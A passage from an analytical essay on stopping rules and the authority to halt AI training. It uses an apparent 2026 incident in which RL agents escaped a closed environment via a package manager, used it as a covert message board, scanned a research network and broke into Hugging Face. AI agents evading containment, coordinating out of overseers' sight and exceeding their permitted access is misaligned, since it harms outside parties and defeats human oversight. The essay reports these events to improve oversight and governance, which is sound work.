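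Demanding proof of alignment would avoid that mistake, but if no company can supply the proof, the demand amounts to a ban on training. Some people would welcome a ban, but anyone who wants training to continue under rules has to accept conditions known to be incomplete and revise them as incidents reveal what is missing. The objection therefore refutes any claim that these rules would make training safe, but it is a reason to reject the rules only if they make people more reckless than they would be without them.

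### Four rules for an imagined training run

Suppose a company is planning a three-month reinforcement learning run in which thousands of agents will practise programming on closed virtual computers. The agents can install software through an internal server but should have no internet access. Before the run begins, the company adopts these rules for training and for any test in which agents can use tools.

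| Form | Trigger | Action | Authority | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The start date arrives without a signed record that testers tried to escape through every service the agents can reach, and that monitoring is on | The run does not start | Head of security | The testers repeat any failed test and find no way out |
| Missing evidence | An hour after a security alert, staff have not shown that the agents stayed within their permissions | Pause the affected runs | On-call engineer | Written evidence that the agents stayed within their permissions, or that engineers have closed the gap |
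| Event | An agent in a closed run reaches the internet | Pause every run that uses the same route | Any employee may call the pause; the on-call engineer carries it out | Engineers close the route and search other runs for the same behaviour |
| Unfinished check | A new run, a larger run or a restart is due while a boundary crossing is still unexplained | The step waits | A reviewer outside the training team | A written account of the cause and extent, or an executive's signed acceptance of the open risk |

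The missing-evidence rule is worded to require proof that the agents stayed within their permissions, because an explanation alone can be too easy to find. In the fialuridine trial, doctors had a mistaken explanation for the rising liver enzymes.

The unfinished-check rule applies to any boundary crossing, serious or not, because an engineer who does not yet understand an event cannot judge well how serious it is. The rule also lets an executive accept an open risk by signing for it, since some questions may never be answered and a rule without exceptions would probably be abandoned within a month. The signature makes each exception visible, and six in a row would themselves be a warning sign.

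The event trigger covers only internet access. It could also have covered messages between agents, which turned out to be central to the July break-in. But few people would have thought to list them in the spring of 2026, so including them here would rely on hindsight.

### What OpenAI saw in May 2026

OpenAI's technical report describes a real case on which these rules can be tested. Agents first got onto the internet through the package manager on May 26. At about that time, the internal team that noticed the agents' message board also saw some instances of forbidden internet access, but the team's observations did not lead to a halt.

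On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package manager as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary.

On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the package manager, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other employees had found it twice. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

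| Rule | First chance to stop something | Days before July 11 | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before the May training runs | More than 46 | Probably not |
| Event | May 26 | 46 | Yes, if the team had reported what it saw |
| Missing evidence | June 27 | 14 | Probably |
| Unfinished check | Any new run after May 26; at the latest, the July 7 restart | 4 to 46 | Yes, if the May sighting had been recorded |

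The precondition rule does worst, because OpenAI had tested the closed environment beforehand and the agents still escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Skilled testers might have found the flaws first, but there is no reason to assume so. The monitoring requirement might have blocked the ExploitGym tests, which ran without monitoring. However, OpenAI's monitoring had focused on agents that wrote code for its staff, and a rule written that spring could easily have had the same gap.

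The case was clearest for the event trigger. The company had prohibited internet access in these runs, and its employees saw agents getting access anyway. Nobody needed to understand why to apply the rule. It would have failed only if the team had kept the sighting to itself or thought it too minor to report, which is roughly what seems to have happened without a rule.

On June 27, the missing-evidence rule would have required the on-call staff to show that the agents had stayed within their permissions. The staff could explain the alert, since agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks. But they also knew that the agents were using the package manager to move through the network, so they probably could not have met that requirement. Tired staff with a plausible explanation might still have signed.

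The unfinished-check rule is the only one of the four that would have connected the observations. The people who restarted the tests in July did not know what another team had seen in May. They would have learned this from a list of open findings, and the team in May would only have had to write down that the sighting was unexplained, without recognising its significance. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the panel's account, pointing out that engineers saw some of the signs in May but grasped their wider meaning only after an audit in July. They think companies should record the time between a signal and an adequate assessment of it, though they do not derive a safe ratio of checking to building from one case.

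### Would stopping have helped?

A stopping rule can trigger on time and still fail to prevent the accident if the condition for restarting is weak. OpenAI in effect stopped on July 5, when it took the package manager offline. It closed the routes it had found and restarted within two days, and the agents found another route within about a day. A halt in May with an equally weak restart condition might have delayed the break-in very little.

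An earlier halt, in May, might still have prevented some of what the model learned about exploiting its surroundings, though how much is guesswork. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had been training while the first board and the internet access existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. By July, engineers could repair the server, but the model had already had weeks of practice.

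### Guarding against hindsight

It is easy to write a rule in December that would have caught an accident in July. One protection against hindsight is to test the rules using only what employees knew at the time. Investigators later found that an agent had tried and failed to reach the internet through the package manager on May 8, and that another had left a note asking for a missing file on May 12. Including these events would make the rules look even better, but they are excluded because nobody appears to have noticed them at the time.

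Another is to use only hazards that the company had already identified. Uncontrolled network traffic from the research environment qualifies, because OpenAI had built its controls partly to prevent it. IST had also already given the general warning. It ran exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

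OpenAI's accounts of the incident differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. Its summary states that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says "could have".

Neither protection deals with false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many other strange events its staff saw that spring and rightly ignored. If there were only five, the event trigger would have interrupted little work, but five thousand would have stopped work constantly, and engineers might have abandoned the trigger before May 26. One accident cannot show whether the trigger is practical, just as researchers cannot judge a drug by looking only at the patients who died.

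A company could find out how often the four rules would have stopped work by applying them to its old records, including those from months when nothing went wrong. Anthropic has already searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins, so a search on the necessary scale is feasible. Several companies would need to share their counts, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

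## Who has the authority to stop, and what rivals do

Even a well-written stopping rule has no effect unless someone has the authority to carry it out. In late August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was still working out who could stop a run and who could approve a restart.

### Four powers

The authority to stop consists of four powers: seeing the evidence, advising a stop, ordering one, and permitting a restart. Medicine and rocketry divide these powers differently.

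| Body | Sees the evidence | Advises a stop | Orders a stop | Permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Yes, by treatment group | Yes | No, the sponsor does | No, but it may advise |
| Launch poll | Each member sees one system | Yes | Yes, one "no-go" holds the count | The launch director, after another poll |
| Range safety officer | Yes, from tracking data | No need | Yes, by destroying the rocket | Nobody, because the flight is over |
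| Drug regulator | What the sponsor reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The range safety officer can act without approval, because there is no time to get it when a rocket is heading for a town. At Cape Canaveral, the officer answers to the Space Force, which runs the launch range, not to the rocket's owner.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a member of a launch poll who says "no-go" doesn't have to persuade anyone else. This makes needless holds more likely. If 20 people each had a 1 percent chance of calling an unnecessary "no-go", 18 percent of countdowns would stop needlessly. NASA can tolerate that because most holds are short and the countdown has time built in for them.

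In a drug trial, the committee has the information and the regulator can halt the trial. If the sponsor disagrees with the committee, it reports the disagreement to the regulator. If an AI company gives outside evaluators the information but no regulator can halt development, the evaluators can do little when the company rejects their warning except publish it.

### Who holds the powers in AI

| Body | Sees the evidence | Advises a stop | Orders a stop | Permits a restart |
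|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Yes | No, the chief executive does | No |
| OpenAI's board committee | Through reports from management | Yes | Yes, for a release | Yes, for a release |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Yes, much as employees do | Yes | No | No |
| Auditors due under the White House accord | As far as their contracts allow | Yes | Only if their contracts say so | Only if their contracts say so |
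| European Commission | On request, and from incident reports | Yes | Yes, for the EU market | Yes, for the EU market |

Since September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. The full board can also reverse management's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. However, the directors depend on management to tell them when there is something to delay or reverse.

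Embedded evaluators could reduce that dependence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei reported in November that the work had begun. An evaluator with that access could have told outsiders during the summer what Anthropic had paused and why, but could not have ordered the pause.

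The European Commission's power is stronger but applies later, once a model is on the European market. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to make a company restrict access to a general-purpose model there, or withdraw or recall it. A model still in training in California isn't on that market, and harm can occur during internal testing, as it did when agents attacked Hugging Face during a company's internal tests.

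The Commission also has to find out that an incident has happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. One likely reason is that the scope of the legal duty to report is unclear.

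In the United States, one proposed framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The check would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The American drug law of 1938 also let a company go ahead if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA had the power to refuse a drug.

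### A supervisor who can halt things

Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the AI laboratories had described who outside the company can stop any of its actions. They propose an independent supervisory team inside each company, with an employee's access, its own funding and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The list would cover starting a training run above a certain amount of computing power, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed environment.

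The model is bank supervision, which Amodei also cites for his embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues think his version leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor's responses escalate in steps that everyone knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order, and at most the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend.

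In their version, all participating companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. At NASA, the people who check software that could endanger astronauts are similarly independent, with separate managers and a separate budget.

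Such a supervisor could have held back Astra in September until someone outside OpenAI accepted its safeguards, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The listed power covers a decision to let agents out of a closed environment, which nobody at OpenAI made. The weak point was the restart in July, so the supervisor's powers would also need to cover resuming work after an unexplained breach.

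Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could fail because it would start as a contract. A company facing a halt that threatened years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but that would bind only willing companies, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that the strongest systems will eventually need a law.

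The contract would also need rules that nobody has written, such as how much evidence justifies a halt, how long it lasts and how a company appeals. Lowering the evidence threshold would stop more dangerous work but also interrupt more safe work. One suggestion is a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. The supervisor would itself need oversight, and it would still rely on the company for access and on the company's former employees for expertise. The fixed costs would burden small developers most.

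A supervisor can have a power and never use it. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that others can review them. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of review, which gives them an interest in its adoption.

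Separate funding is the best part of the proposal because it removes the most obvious reason for an outsider to keep quiet, but it doesn't give a company a reason to sign, especially if its competitors refuse. Under the proposal, the power to halt work would take effect only after a set number of companies had joined, as with some treaties.

### What happens to a company that stops alone

Medicine and rocketry offer little guidance about rivals, because in both fields stopping prevents the harm even if rivals continue. When NASA called off a countdown because of a hydrogen leak, no other country's rocket became more likely to catch fire. A drug company that halts a trial may lose sales to a rival, but the rival's drug has to pass its own trials under the same regulator.

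If an AI developer stops, a rival may cause the same harm instead. Anthropic made this argument when it withdrew its unconditional commitment, and added that it would lose useful safety research by pausing. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the claim about research.

Suppose a careful company has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and each of two rivals has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

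1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 11.6%

If the careful company stops for the year and nothing else changes, the chance falls:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8%

Stopping alone still helps, but it removes only about a sixth of the danger. Now suppose the careful company's research had been making its rivals safer, and without it their risk rises to 6 percent each:

1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.6%

A pause in training could achieve nothing, but how likely that is depends mostly on its length. A company that stops training for a month can keep studying its existing models and publishing the results, so its rivals would hardly become more dangerous. After a three-year pause, its models would be obsolete, and much of its research might be too.

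The competitive disadvantage from a pause also depends on how long it lasts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such a disadvantage. But OpenAI released a new model in November after a four-week pause that ended in late October. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the model behind this estimate makes the postponement slightly too short.

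If that is even roughly right, competition is a poor reason to reject rules that stop work for hours or weeks, but a much better reason to doubt that one company would keep a promise to stop for years.

### Clauses about competitors

Both companies account for competitors in their policies. Anthropic commits to a delay only when its competitors are well behind or have strong safety measures. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would try to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

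None of the clauses requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries people most.

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

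The objection to such clauses is that they undo the precommitment. A company binds itself in advance because it expects to be under pressure later, and much of that pressure comes from competitors. A rule that lapses when a rival catches up is gone when the company most needs it.

Two companies with Anthropic's policy could also race each other at full speed without either breaking it. Neither would have a clear lead or be able to show that the other was safe. Each would be waiting for evidence about the other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. The commitment to delay requires clear or strong evidence, so the company may continue if it is uncertain, whereas the Shuttle's lightning rules prohibited launch in that case.

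OpenAI's clause is better in this respect, because the company must confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes anything. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum to its most careless competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 30 percent, OpenAI could in principle drop to 31 percent. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

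Still, Anthropic's history suggests that a company may be more likely to keep a conditional promise than an absolute one. Anthropic has also made it harder to justify proceeding on the grounds that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the Risk Report along with the two executives who normally approve it.

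A stopping rule that depends on what competitors do can work if competitors can meet its condition and a neutral party can check whether they have. Several proposals for AI companies to stop together are based on this idea.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Once notified, other developers do the same. They all investigate, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

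The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the powers.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
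| Law | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted a law eventually. A developer can break a contract and pay the penalty, which might cost less than losing its lead. The contract may also be illegal. American and European competition laws forbid many agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Companies may avoid that problem if each signs separately with the same auditor. Amodei also expects some forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons.

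Companies could also misuse the trigger. A leading company might call a pause to preserve its lead, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar suspicion about Amodei's call for a slower pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's situation is a good reason not to let any competitor control the trigger, though it doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong.

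### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit the gap in capability between people and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two proposed principles in full. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold should depend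 on whether people can still monitor what models do.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is √16, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

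A company can calculate perplexity repeatedly during training, long before it can test the finished model's behavior, so perplexity could serve as an early limit. But the score depends on the text and on whether the model works in whole words or smaller pieces, so rivals would need the same hidden text and the same unit to compare scores. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to probe its surroundings, as it did before the July break-in, without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

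Whether people can monitor a model is much more closely tied to the harm. It is also an awkward measure for OpenAI, which disclosed in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and released it anyway. So far, OpenAI has proposed a unit of measurement without a limit or anyone to enforce one. As Constantin notes, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too dismissive of a company offering to accept shared constraints.

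### Amodei's legislative principles

Amodei published his own proposals the same day. In June, he had called for mandatory testing and for the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His new proposals include five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

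Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could follow a defined procedure to block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. No outside body in the table of AI institutions now has this power. Lifland supports giving the government this power, despite expecting constant disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

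The speed limit avoids part of that dispute because nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Someone would still have to decide what "significantly" means. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

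In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. He is less convinced that what Anthropic considers responsible practice would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Pausing first and then negotiating

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

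Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to make such systems safe. In September, Amodei wrote that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country wouldn't provide enough time.

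In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was overblown, because pauses would be short and export controls limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Chinese models have since come close to the frontier. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if the United States paused alone, Chinese models would eventually overtake American ones and pose the same danger.

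Lifland's plan partly answers this by making the pause conditional on the talks. If the American lead were six months and negotiations failed after three, the United States would resume development with about half its lead. That would be a serious loss if the talks never had a chance, but a minor one compared with the benefit if they prevented a race that neither country could win safely.

| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who orders it | How it deals with rivals |
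|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | An auditor or regulator, in the stronger versions | Every participant pauses |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a shared threshold without adequate safeguards | Not specified | All leading developers accept the same limits |
| Amodei | Unacceptable risk; a waiting period for each much stronger model | The government | A law for American companies, export controls and talks with China |
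| AI Futures Project | Nothing further, since it wants a pause now | Not specified | An international agreement, with a slow restart if talks fail |

Any agreement with China would need a way to catch cheating. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, although neither trusted the other. Inspectors at a data centre can count chips as those inspectors counted missiles, but they would need access to the company's records to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work.
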